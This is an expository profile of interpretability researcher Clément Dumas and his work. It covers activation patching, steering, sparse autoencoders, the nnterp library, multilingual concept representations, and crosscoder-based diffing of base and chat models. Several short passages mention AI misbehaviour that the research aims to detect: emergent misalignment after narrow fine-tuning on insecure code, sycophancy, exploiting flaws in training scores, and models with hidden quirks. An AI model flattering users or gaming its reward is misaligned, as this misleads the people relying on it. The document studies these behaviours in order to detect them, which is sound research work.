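# Clément Dumas on model diffing, fine-tuning traces and multilingual representations

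## Dumas's path into interpretability and the tools the work uses

Clément Dumas is a researcher in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what goes on inside a trained neural network. Dumas mostly studies large language models, particularly what their activations represent and how training changes them. An activation is the vector of numbers a model computes for a given token (a word or piece of a word) at a given layer. Fine-tuning is the further training that turns a general text predictor into a chat assistant or gives it a narrower speciality. Most of Dumas's recent papers try to work out how fine-tuning changes a model's activations, which is much harder than observing how it changes the model's answers.

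According to Dumas's forum profile in June 2026, Dumas was working on model diffing with Neel Nanda and Julian Minder in an extension of MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. Model diffing is the study of how fine-tuning changes a model's internals.

### From reinforcement learning to language models

Dumas studied computer science at the École Normale Supérieure Paris-Saclay, a selective French institution that trains teachers and researchers. Dumas's CV lists a double bachelor's degree there in 2022–2023 and two research master's programmes, the last in 2024–2025. In autumn 2022, according to an earlier CV, Dumas attended a one-week AI alignment camp and an interpretability hackathon that featured Nanda.

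Dumas's first research project was on reinforcement learning and had little to do with interpretability. In summer 2023 Dumas spent two months as an intern under Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, as described on the project page *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023). A reinforcement-learning agent normally learns to collect as much reward as it can. The agents in *Aspiration-Based Q-Learning*, the blog post that came out of the internship, aim instead for an expected gain set in advance. One reader took this to mean maximising the chance of harvesting exactly X apples, and Dumas replied that the agent aims for an average of X apples over many trials. If one action yields 4 apples on average and another yields 10, an agent aiming for 7 can choose between them with a fair coin toss. The algorithms showed promise in multi-armed bandits, where an agent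 repeatedly picks among options with unknown payouts, but fell short in more complex settings.

In October 2023 Dumas began working in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) under Walter Laurito, where he turned to studying what an agent's activations contain. The group tried to apply Contrast-Consistent Search, a method built for language models, to game-playing agents. In language models, the method uses no labels and looks for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values. The group hoped to find where an agent represents how good its current position is. The middle layers were hard to probe because, Dumas reported, which side the ball was on or approaching stood out very strongly there. A probe can easily pick up such a feature because it correlates with winning and losing.

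The group stayed with a multiplayer game until the programme ended. Dumas later posted a collaborator's notes for a single-player version:

- Run a near-optimal agent, and several noisier copies of it, through a game, and record the activations in every state.
- Train a linear probe to turn each activation into an estimate of future reward. Some of the proposed training terms use the true rewards. Another uses none, and only requires the good agent's estimates to exceed those of its noisy copies.
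- Compare the estimates with the returns the agent actually gets in games held out from training.

Charlie Steiner, a commenter, objected that using the true reward in a training term is a kind of cheating. This is a real problem because a probe trained on the rewards may learn to predict them from the state of the game, in which case the probe would show nothing about what the agent computes.

Dumas turned to language models in January 2024, with a project on Sam Marks's hypothesis that they represent the "exclusive or" (XOR) of arbitrary pairs of features. XOR is true when exactly one of the two features is present. A probe that computes plain "or" scores about 75% on this task, because the two functions differ in only one of four cases. In Pythia-70m, a very small model, Dumas and colleagues found that a probe beat that score only at the last layer and only at training step 16,000.

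Dumas next interned at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, with Chris Wendler and Robert West. The internship led to *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2025), a multilingual study presented at the ACL conference. Dumas then joined the winter 2025 cohort of MATS, with Nanda as mentor. According to MATS, the cohort had about 80 fellows, and its main phase lasted ten weeks, from January through March.

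Since then, Dumas has worked mostly on fine-tuning. This work includes papers on crosscoders, which are sparse dictionaries shared by two models, and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), published at ICLR 2026. Dumas had a smaller part in *Activation Oracles* (2025), in which Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained language models to answer plain-language questions about activation vectors. Dumas and Minder implemented the experiments that applied these oracles to emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly.

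The most recent paper, *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), compares an original model with its fine-tuned version using only logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token. The method runs both models over ordinary web text, records the K tokens at each position whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, and counts which tokens appear most often. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may score "cake" higher even where the text is unrelated to baking. The method found more relevant tokens than the group's earlier activation-based one, including when the training data held twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text. Dumas is the third of the paper's four authors.

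### Tools for reading and changing activations

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, keeps one running vector for each token. Every layer reads that vector and adds something to it. This running vector is the **residual stream**. If x is the vector that enters a layer, the vector that leaves is, in most models,

x′ = x + a + m

where a comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and m from a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. Take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". At the final token the stream starts out as little more than the vector for "of", and by the last layer it has to contain something that favours "Paris". Because the vector has the same length at every layer, a researcher can copy it, compare it or add to it anywhere along the way.

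**Activation patching** means copying an activation from one run of a model into another to see what it causes. For example, a researcher runs "The capital of France is", saves the residual stream at the last token after some layer, and writes it into the same position and layer while the model processes "The capital of England is". If the model now answers "Paris", the copied vector was enough to carry the answer. If the researcher copies the vector at too early a layer, it holds nothing about France yet, and the model still answers "London". Patching is therefore a causal test, and repeating it layer by layer shows roughly where the information reaches the last token.

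The **logit lens** reads a model's activations without changing them. It applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate activation, skipping the remaining layers, to get a probability for every token in the vocabulary. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, it might show "Paris" becoming the most likely token some layers before the end. The method assumes that intermediate layers store information in a form the output layer can decode, which is often untrue of early layers. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, also used a newer variant, the Jacobian lens, which corrects for the way representations change between layers and so works better early on. The two lenses are identical at the last layer.

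A **Patchscope** uses the model itself to put an activation's content into words. The researcher inserts the activation into a simple prompt, typically one that sets up a pattern of repetition, such as "cat is cat, hello is hello, x is", where it replaces the activation at "x". If the inserted activation came from the end of "Eiffel Tower", a continuation like "Eiffel" suggests that it encoded the landmark. Language models produce fluent continuations for almost any input, so researchers need to compare the result with what the same prompt produces when nothing is inserted.

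**Steering** adds a chosen vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations x while the model generates text, so x becomes x + αv. For example, if v is the average activation on cheerful reviews minus the average on gloomy ones, adding it should make the output more cheerful. If α is too high, the text becomes incoherent, which is easy to mistake for an interesting effect. Dumas once asked a researcher, Alexandra Abbas, whether the odd results she had reported at early layers meant only that steering there broke the model. She confirmed that they did, and said every response at layers 2 and 3 was invalid.

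Dumas has argued that steering along a direction, or removing that direction from the activations, is more or less sufficient to tell whether a model uses the corresponding feature. Bilal Chughtai replied that this standard is too low, because intervening on a direction that is merely close to the one the model uses would also change its behaviour, and nobody knows in advance what the ideal behaviour after the intervention should look like. Chughtai granted that the test gives some signal about causation, so the objection applies to the stronger claim that a researcher has found the model's own unit of representation.

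A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is an attempt to find such units without naming them beforehand. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, the d's are the learned directions, and training pushes almost all of the strengths f to zero for any given activation. Each dictionary entry is called a latent and ideally stands for a single concept. For example, one latent might be active only on mentions of baking. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, in a 2023 abstract that MATS lists among its research, reported that such directions were easier to interpret than those from alternative methods. But when Szablewski and colleagues tried SAEs on models of about a billion parameters that they had trained to have hidden quirks, they found little valid signal and left SAEs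 out of their main results.

### nnterp: one set of names for many models

All of these tools need code that accesses a specific part of a running model, and the name of that part differs from model to model. HuggingFace's transformers library, the usual source of open models, keeps GPT-2's layers under `model.transformer.h` and LLaMA's under `model.model.layers`, so an experiment written for one fails on the other.

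In *nnterp* (2025), a single-author paper on a software library of the same name, Dumas describes the existing ways around this problem. TransformerLens, which Nanda and Joseph Bloom released in 2022, reimplements each architecture under uniform names. That is pleasant to work with, but somebody has to write every new architecture by hand, and the copy can differ numerically from the original. NNsight, which Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues present in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), instead works directly on the original HuggingFace code. Researchers can therefore study exactly the model its developers released, but they have to work with the inconsistent names.

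nnterp is a thin layer on top of NNsight that changes the names and leaves the computation alone. For GPT-2 it turns `transformer` into `model`, `h` into `layers`, `attn` into `self_attn`, and the final normalisation step `transformer.ln_f` into `ln_final`. LLaMA needs less, because the standard scheme is close to LLaMA's own, and the main step is to move `model.layers` to `layers`. From then on `model.layers_output[5]` returns the output of the same numbered layer in either model, and assigning a new value to that expression overwrites it. Activation patching thus comes down to reading the expression in one run and setting it in another. The logit lens, Patchscope and steering come ready-made: Dumas, in *nnterp*'s package description, gives `model.steer(layers=[5, 10], steering_vector=steering_vector, factor=1.5)` as the way to add one and a half times a vector at two layers.

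The library also accounts for differences in tokenization when measuring results. Models predict tokens, and "London" may be one token or start with the fragment "Lon", depending on whether a space precedes it. For each target word, nnterp therefore collects the possible first tokens, with and without the word-start marker, and adds up the probabilities across a whole category of answers.

The uniform interface matters for correctness as well as convenience, as a change in version 4.54 of HuggingFace's library showed. Before then, a Qwen or LLaMA layer returned a tuple, a list-like package whose first item held the activations, so researchers' code typically used item 0. From 4.54, the layer returned the activations directly, and item 0 became the activations for only the first prompt in the batch. The old code still ran without an error message, and according to Dumas, many interpretability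 experiments acquired silent bugs. nnterp's tests detected the change on the first day.

Those tests run whenever a user loads a model. They check that

- each module's output has the expected shape;
- attention probabilities, the weights with which a token draws on other tokens, sum to 1;
- an intervention on the activations really changes the model's output;
- skipping layers preserves causality, meaning that the effects appear only where they should.

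Dumas calls these sanity checks and does not claim that they guarantee correctness. A mistake that leaves every shape intact can still pass. Attention probabilities are the weakest part, because reading them requires a slower version of the attention code and the hook depends on variable names that HuggingFace may change in any release. NDIF's *Model Validation & Testing*, in the newer documentation, adds that a model may transform the probabilities after the point where nnterp reads them, and that renaming may cause different behaviour in some edge cases. Dumas also reasons that such a thin wrapper must inherit NNsight's performance, which is plausible, but the paper has no speed measurements of its own.

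The paper gives different figures for how many models nnterp covers. Its abstract gives 16 architecture families and a later section gives 21, while its appendix lists 26 model classes that passed the tests, although access to attention probabilities doesn't work for four of them. The package description for version 1.3.0, current in October 2026, gives no number. The appendix figure is the more reliable one because readers can check it class by class. According to the documentation, nnterp probably works with a model outside that list if the model loads successfully.

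Dumas started the nnterp code repository in August 2024, and by January 2026 it belonged to the team behind NNsight (NDIF, *nnterp*, 2024). NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, runs NNsight experiments on shared remote hardware for researchers who cannot host a large model. A 2026 conference abstract from the group, *NDIF*, lists nnterp, NNsight and a platform called Workbench as its three core tools. The group surveyed 184 recent interpretability studies and found a 40% gap on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, between the models researchers usually analyse and the frontier systems of the time.

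## Whether models represent concepts independently of language

*Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas's first paper on multilingual models, uses activation patching to study how a model represents the meaning of a word. A model that handles English and French could turn "cat" and "chat" into one shared representation of the animal and keep track of the language separately. Or it could have a different representation of the animal for each language and learn to convert between them. Dumas and colleagues tested these possibilities mainly on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. Dumas and Chris Wendler are equal first authors. The group first presented a shorter version, *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?* (2024), at an ICML workshop.

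### English words in the middle layers

The question came out of an earlier study of Llama 2, which Meta trained on text that was about 90% English. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave the models prompts with one obvious next word and applied the logit lens after every layer. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave "fleur" without a translation. The logit lens produced nothing meaningful in the first half of the layers. In the middle layers it produced the English word "flower", and the Chinese word replaced it only near the end. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, English dominated from about layer 41 to layer 70.

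Wendler and colleagues proposed that Llama 2's middle layers work with abstract concepts, and that English words lie closest to these concepts because the training text was mostly English. On this account, "flower" is the nearest word to a representation that belongs to no particular language. They were cautious about concluding that the model translates its input into English, works out the answer and translates it back, because most of each middle-layer activation pointed in directions that had little to do with predicting the next token.

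The logit lens could not test this account because it only reads activations. An activation may resemble the output vector for "flower" even if no later layer uses that resemblance. The lens also misses information that is not directly related to the next token. A causal test has to change the concept and check whether the language stays the same, or change the language and check whether the concept does.

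### Copying activations between two translation prompts

Dumas and colleagues paired translation prompts that differed in concept, input language and output language. A source prompt might ask for the German word for "book" to be translated into Italian, and the target prompt for the French word for "lemon" to be translated into Chinese. Each prompt began with five example translations. They patched the activation of the source prompt's last token into the same place in the target prompt's run, one layer at a time, for 200 pairs of prompts.

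To score the results, they added up the probabilities of every accepted translation's first token, using the multilingual dictionary BabelNet. French, for example, has "magasin", "boutique" and "commerce" for a shop. They also discarded pairs in which two possible answers began with the same token. The most probable answer depended on the layer:

| Layer of the copied activation | Most probable answer |
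|---|---|
| about 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| about 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian ("limone") |
| about 16–31 | "book" in Italian ("libro") |

The model outputs "limone", the correct answer to neither prompt, because the activation copied at layers 12–16 already determines that the answer will be in Italian but does not yet contain "book". The later layers therefore take the concept from the rest of the target prompt, which still contains the French word for "lemon". If the concept had reached the last token before the output language, copying the activation at some range of layers would have produced "book" in Chinese, but none did.

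If copying early-layer activations from one prompt to another leaves the answer unchanged, the two prompts might just have similar activations there. To check this, Dumas and colleagues copied activations from prompts in the same format but with random words in random languages, so that there was no translation task to infer. Accuracy did not drop at layers 0–11. In these layers, the last token, an opening quotation mark, seems to do little more than mark where the answer goes.

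### The averaging argument

A fixed order does not show that the concept itself is free of language. Dumas and colleagues set out two hypotheses that both fit the results so far:

- H1: the model represents concept and language independently. It works out the output language, then the concept, and finally looks up the word for that concept in that language.
- H2: a concept is always entangled with its language. The model represents something like "book-in-German" and needs a separate conversion for each pair of languages.

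In their next experiment, they copied activations at the last token of the word to be translated instead of the last token of the prompt. They replaced activations from a chosen layer to the last, because the concept moves to the end of the prompt over several layers. This time the model produced "book" in Chinese, as long as the replacement began at or before layer 15. Both hypotheses predict that result, since a German–Chinese conversion would also work on "book-in-German".

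Averaging was meant to separate them. Under H1, the activation for a word can be written as

z = z_concept + z_language

If a researcher averages the activations for "book" from five prompts in different languages, the concept part is the same in all of them and survives:

average z = z_concept + (average of the five z_language vectors)

The model should still be able to translate it. Under H2, the representations share no common part for the average to preserve. The average would mix "book-in-German", "book-in-Dutch" and so on, and performance should fall because no language-pair conversion was built to handle that mixture.

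The five input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. The Chinese word for "book" had a higher probability with the averaged activation than with the activation from a single prompt. As a control, Dumas and colleagues averaged over five different sets of examples while keeping German as the input and Italian as the output. This did not improve the result, so the gain came from mixing languages rather than from averaging alone. They compare averaging across languages to a majority vote, in which some languages' words lead to the right concept more reliably than others.

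This rules out H2 as they stated it, but not a partial entanglement. Suppose the true form is

z = z_concept + z_language + e

where e is a distortion specific to each combination of concept and language. If the five distortions are unrelated and about equally large, their average is only about 45% as long as one of them (1/√5). The averaged activation is then closer to the pure concept than any single one, and translation improves. Averaging over German–Italian prompts would leave the German distortion in place, which fits the control too. Partial entanglement therefore predicts both results. The majority-vote explanation even seems to require something like e, because if every language supplied exactly the same concept vector there would be nothing to vote on. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that finer probing is needed to find subtler entanglement.

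The choice of languages also weakens the main experiment. The target answer was in Chinese, and Chinese was also one of the five input languages, so a fifth of the average came from prompts that already contained the word the model had to produce. Even a model with entangled concepts might have used that word.

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) defines two concepts as causally separable if intervening on one leaves the distribution of the other unchanged. Meeting this definition would be much stronger evidence of independence than a rise in the probability of one correct word.

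### Writing definitions from averaged activations

The model answers a translation prompt with only one word, so Dumas and colleagues also tested whether it could write a definition from an averaged activation. The prompt gave a few words with short definitions, such as "apple" with a description of its skin colour, and ended with a new word. They replaced the activations at that word with those for a different concept, averaged across several languages, and let the model write a definition.

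They scored each definition by its similarity to BabelNet's definitions, using a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. Definitions produced from averaged activations scored about as well as those the model wrote when given the word itself, or better. Activations from translation prompts and from definition prompts gave similar results, which suggests that the model represents a concept similarly in both tasks. For definitions in English and French, none of the source prompts used the target language, so this experiment avoids the problem with Chinese. But the advantage of averaging was slight, and a similarity score can reward a definition that is on topic but wrong.

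The improvement in translation also appeared in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, a model trained specifically to be multilingual. The order in which the models determine language and concept was less clear. In Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, the layers that produced the target concept in the source language did so less strongly, and Dumas and colleagues infer that these models determine language and concept closer to the same time.

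### A different order in factual recall

*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reports similar experiments on factual prompts, which found what both groups describe as the opposite order. A factual prompt has a subject (France), a relation (the capital of) and a language. In one experiment, Fierro and colleagues copied the last token's activation from "France's capital is" into a Spanish prompt asking for France's official language. When they did this at middle layers, the model often answered with the capital, in Spanish, so the activation carried the relation before it carried the output language.

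The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because a relation is closer to the task the model has to perform than to a concept in Dumas's sense, and in a translation prompt the output language is a large part of that task. Fierro and colleagues also copied activations from "France's capital is" into a Spanish prompt about Germany's capital. At some layers, this made the model give Germany's capital in English. In both studies, then, the output language reaches the last token before the content of the answer does.

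Fierro and colleagues found this sequence in XGLM and EuroLLM, which share Llama's general design but were trained on a more even mix of languages. In mT5, which processes the input in a separate network before generating output, relation and language appeared in about the same layers, and the researchers could not tell whether they were entangled. The order Dumas found is therefore best treated as specific to word translation in certain models.

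### What later work supports and qualifies

Later studies support the main result for common words, but they also make the shared representation look less neutral between languages. In the closest follow-up, *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the averaging experiment at 26 points in the training of EuroLLM-1.7B. They used 398 concepts with human translations, compared with about 100 in earlier work, and counted an answer as correct only if the whole word matched. They also excluded English and both languages of the target prompt from the average.

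For most language pairs, translation from the averaged activation was at least as accurate as ordinary translation, even early in training. The gains were largest when the output was English, smaller for Chinese and smallest for Russian. With French or Spanish input, patching caused more errors on the rarest words. These results are good evidence for a shared representation that some languages and words connect to better than others.

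Körner and colleagues then had native speakers check the answers, and found that some of the improvement came from the model choosing a different meaning of an ambiguous word, rather than from better translation. The French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". EuroLLM translated it as "avocado" before patching and as "attorney", the answer in the dataset, afterwards. Few other languages use one word for both, so averaging across languages favours the meaning their words share. Similarly, the model at first copied the French "tour" unchanged into English, and after patching wrote "tower". Averaging over one language pair would not resolve such ambiguities, which may also explain part of Dumas's control result. The effect still depends on meaning, so it is evidence for shared concepts, but the higher probability is a poor measure of how cleanly a model separates them from language.

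In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues identified attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) that copy the meaning of a whole word. Disabling these heads damaged translation and synonym matching but left exact copying intact. When the researchers instead disabled heads that copy token by token, Llama 2 7B paraphrased sentences it had been asked to repeat. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) provides similar causal evidence for grammar by showing that intervening on features shared across languages changed the grammar of a model's translations.

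Anthropic's researchers reached a similar conclusion with a much more capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in several languages and traced which features, comparable to the latents of a sparse autoencoder, led to the answer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active in each language, and that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. The researchers could change the operation, the word or the output language separately, although turning "opposite" into "synonym" required activating features at six times their usual strength. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes the same pattern in a Llama model with only a billion parameters. Its middle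 layers were the least tied to a language, even on prompts about the best local dish.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, the shared features had stronger direct connections to English output words than to words in other languages. Lisa Schut, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar go further, arguing in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) that the internal space is itself specific to a language. They found that this varied between models and that grammatical words did not necessarily pass through English. Dumas and colleagues suggest that Western cultural biases could spread through a shared concept space, but they did not test this.

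*Double Trouble* (2026) provides more direct evidence of entanglement by comparing models trained on English alone with matched models trained on English plus another language. Across 32 comparisons, adding the second language changed how English concepts related to one another by more than the usual variation between English-only training runs, even after the models' representations were aligned. Languages can therefore share a concept space that still depends on which languages the model was trained on.

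Dumas and colleagues took all their concepts from a list of 200 picturable English words, such as "book" and "lemon", for which most languages have a close equivalent. They note that they did not study words like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature. In *Language Unalignability*, Hsieh and Lian (2026) argue that the assumption that meanings correspond across languages is wrong in principle for some kinds of expression, including honorifics. In nine models, they found that activations grouped Yami, an Austronesian language with little training text, with related and similarly rare languages. But they did not show that intervening on language-specific neurons works better than intervening on random ones.

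## Finding what chat fine-tuning adds to a model

After the multilingual work, Dumas moved from comparing prompts within one model to comparing two versions of the same model, which is called model diffing. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) give two reasons for this in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. Fine-tuning uses far less compute than pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, and makes more targeted changes, so its effects should be easier to understand than the whole model. Many behaviours that worry safety researchers also emerge during fine-tuning, such as flattering users or exploiting flaws in how training scores answers. They ask whether model diffing could have warned OpenAI about a model update that was absurdly sycophantic.

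The first reason is an expectation that still needs testing, because a small change can be hard to interpret. Dumas and colleagues also acknowledge that base models, which have only been pretrained, probably already show some of these behaviours. Fine-tuning may then change only how often a behaviour appears and what triggers it, which a method that looks for new concepts could miss.

### The crosscoder

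Anthropic researchers introduced the crosscoder in 2024. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. A researcher runs the same text through the base model and the chat model and records both activations, h_base and h_chat, for each token at one layer. From this pair, the crosscoder computes a single strength f for each latent. It then rebuilds both activations using the same strengths but separate directions:

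h_base ≈ b_base + Σ f_j d_j,base

h_chat ≈ b_chat + Σ f_j d_j,chat

If only the chat model represents a concept, the latent for that concept does not help reconstruct the base model's activations, so its base direction should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore took a near-zero base direction as a sign that fine-tuning had introduced the concept.

Kissane and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model (*Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, 2024). As in Anthropic's work, the latents fell into three groups: most had directions of similar length in both models, about 225 were specific to the chat model, and about 60 were specific to the base model.

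In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, Julian Minder, Dumas and colleagues trained a larger crosscoder, with 73,728 latents, on the same pair of models. It had 3,176 chat-only latents, but most of those they examined seemed to be noise, and the paper explains why. Minder and Dumas developed the ideas and experiments together, and both wrote the training code. Minder implemented most of the measurements of how specific each latent is to the chat model, and Dumas implemented most of the causal analysis.

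### How the L1 penalty produces false differences

The original crosscoder keeps its latents sparse with an L1 penalty, which adds this term to the training loss:

μ Σ f_j (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖)

Here ‖d‖ is the length of a direction and μ sets the weight of the penalty. Because the penalty applies to each of the two lengths separately, it can push one of them to zero. This is useful when a concept is missing from one model, but Minder and colleagues found that it also produces two kinds of false chat-only latent.

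They call the first Complete Shrinkage. As an illustration, suppose that a latent has strength 1 and that its base direction ought to have length a. Training picks the length s that minimises

(a − s)² + λs

where λ is the weight of the penalty in this simplified problem. The best s is a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With a = 0.1 and λ = 0.3, s is 0, so the base direction disappears. If the concept is twice as strong in the chat model, with a = 0.2, the chat direction keeps a length of 0.05. The latent now looks chat-only, although both models represent the concept.

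In Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. Suppose the concept has strength 1 and a direction of length 1 in both models. One shared latent incurs a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Two separate latents incur (1 + 0) + (0 + 1) = 2, so the L1 penalty doesn't favor the shared one.

The split can even save space in the dictionary. If both models represent a concept identically, but each also uses it in some contexts where the other does not, an accurate dictionary would need three latents, one each for the shared, base-only and chat-only uses. The L1 crosscoder can achieve the same loss with two, one for all the base model's uses of the concept and one for all the chat model's.

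Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents that pointed in almost the same direction. About 60% of these pairs were active mainly in different contexts. Fine-tuning may therefore leave a concept's representation unchanged but alter when the model uses it.

### Latent Scaling and the BatchTopK crosscoder

To detect these artifacts, the researchers developed Latent Scaling, which ignores the length of the base direction. It takes a latent's chat direction d and its strengths f(x_i) on many tokens, and finds the multiplier β that best fits a set of target vectors y_i:

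β = argmin over β of Σ ‖β f(x_i) d − y_i‖²

This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

β = Σ f(x_i)(d · y_i) / (‖d‖² Σ f(x_i)²)

They compute β once for each model and divide the base value by the chat value. A ratio near 0 means that the concept is almost absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. Each artifact has its own ratio:

- For the **error ratio**, the targets are whatever the other latents fail to explain in each model's activations. A high ratio indicates Complete Shrinkage. In the illustration above, β is 0.1/0.05 = 2 for the base model and 0.2/0.05 = 4 for the chat model, which gives a ratio of 0.5.
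- For the **reconstruction ratio**, the targets are the crosscoder's own reconstructions of the activations. A high ratio indicates Latent Decoupling, because other latents already add the same direction to the base model's reconstruction.

Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio below 0.5. These cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary, but the L1 results do not depend much on them. Of the 3,176 chat-only latents, 2,132 had a ratio above 0.6.

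The fix was to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which limits how many latents can be active. With a limit of 100 per token, BatchTopK keeps the largest contributions across a batch of text and sets the rest to zero, so that an average of 100 latents are active per token. A short base direction no longer incurs a penalty of its own. BatchTopK also discourages splitting a concept, because two separate latents take up two active slots instead of the one that a shared latent needs.

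In an expanded version of the paper, Minder and colleagues compared the two crosscoders on five pairs of models, including one fine-tuned on medical text and one trained further on reasoning. The table shows how many latents appeared to exist only in the fine-tuned model, and how many of those were spurious because their ratio was above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: found | L1: spurious | BatchTopK: found | BatchTopK: spurious |
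|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

BatchTopK is a clear improvement for chat models, but it avoided false positives in the medical and reasoning models only by finding nothing. Latent Scaling with a looser cutoff of 0.4 picked out 55 latents in the medical model's BatchTopK crosscoder, but only 2 in the reasoning model's. The crosscoder may be a poor tool for finding the smaller changes that narrower training makes.

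### What the chat-specific latents respond to

The chat-only latents in Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder were much easier to interpret. One responds to false information from the user. Its activation was about 48 when a user placed the Eiffel Tower in Texas and 0 when the user placed it in Paris. Another responds to questions about the model's own experiences, with an activation of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?"

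Several latents relate to refusal, each with a different trigger. One activated strongly on a request for bomb-making instructions. Another did not activate on that request but did on a hostile remark about French people. Steering the model with these latents made it refuse to answer a harmless question about making cheese, and the reason it gave depended on the latent.

About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. To test how much these positions matter, Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations on template tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else, then ran the chat model's remaining layers. This reproduced the chat model's output about as well as, or slightly better than, adding the most chat-specific half of the latents they tested.

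Part of this effect may come from the base model being unfamiliar with the format. Kissane and colleagues had avoided Gemma's official chat template because it often broke the base model. Minder and colleagues suggest that this choice may help explain why the earlier crosscoder had fewer chat-only latents.

Dumas and colleagues also looked for what chat training adds by gradually replacing the layers of the base Gemma model with those of the chat model. With half the layers replaced, the model followed instructions but kept the base model's blunt style. When asked who had trained it, the mixed model at first claimed to be ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. It identified itself as Google's Gemma only after the replacement had passed layers 20–25. They suggest that the chat layers already represented "I am a chatbot" and the remaining base layers completed this with the chatbot most familiar from their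 training text, but they did not test this directly.

### Whether the latents change behaviour

An interpretable latent may still have little effect on what the model does. To measure the effect, Minder and colleagues added a set S of latents to the base model's activations:

h_S = h_base + Σ f_j d_j,chat, summed over the latents in S

They passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and compared the output with the real chat model's output, on 512 conversations. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

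KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t)), summed over all possible next tokens t

Here p is the hybrid's probability for a token and q is the chat model's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the hybrid puts more probability on tokens that are unlikely under the chat model. The baseline was the unchanged base activation passed through the chat model's later layers.

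Replacing all the latents reduced the divergence by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over the first nine tokens measured. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well, so BatchTopK mainly improved how the information was divided among latents. The researchers then ranked BatchTopK's 3,176 most chat-leaning latents by the relative lengths of their two directions. Over the first nine tokens, the top half reduced the divergence by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. This ranking failed to identify the important latents in the L1 crosscoder, but ranking them by Latent Scaling gave results nearly as good as BatchTopK's.

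This test is stricter than checking whether steering has a visible effect. It also meets one of paper co-author Bilal Chughtai's objections to steering, because the chat model's own output shows what the intervention should produce. Chughtai's other objection, about directions that are only close to the right one, still applies.

The crosscoder also missed a lot. Over full responses, the part of the chat activation it failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than the part it reconstructed. Minder and colleagues consider it a significant limitation that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a latent for a new concept from one for an old concept that the chat model uses in different contexts.

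### Training on the difference instead

Dumas and colleagues then asked whether model diffing needs crosscoders at all. Even with BatchTopK, a crosscoder favours shared latents. In an example from the crosscoder paper, a shared latent reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, while a chat-only latent reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. If there is room for only one, the crosscoder learns the shared latent. The researchers had tried selecting the top latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents, but it also increased Latent Decoupling and did not yield more chat-specific latents.

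They therefore tried a simpler method, training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on h_chat − h_base. This difference SAE spends its whole dictionary on what changed. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the KL gap between the baseline and the chat model, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. What each method failed to reconstruct closed 30% and 60% respectively. (These figures need not add up to 100%, because the later layers do not process the two parts independently.)

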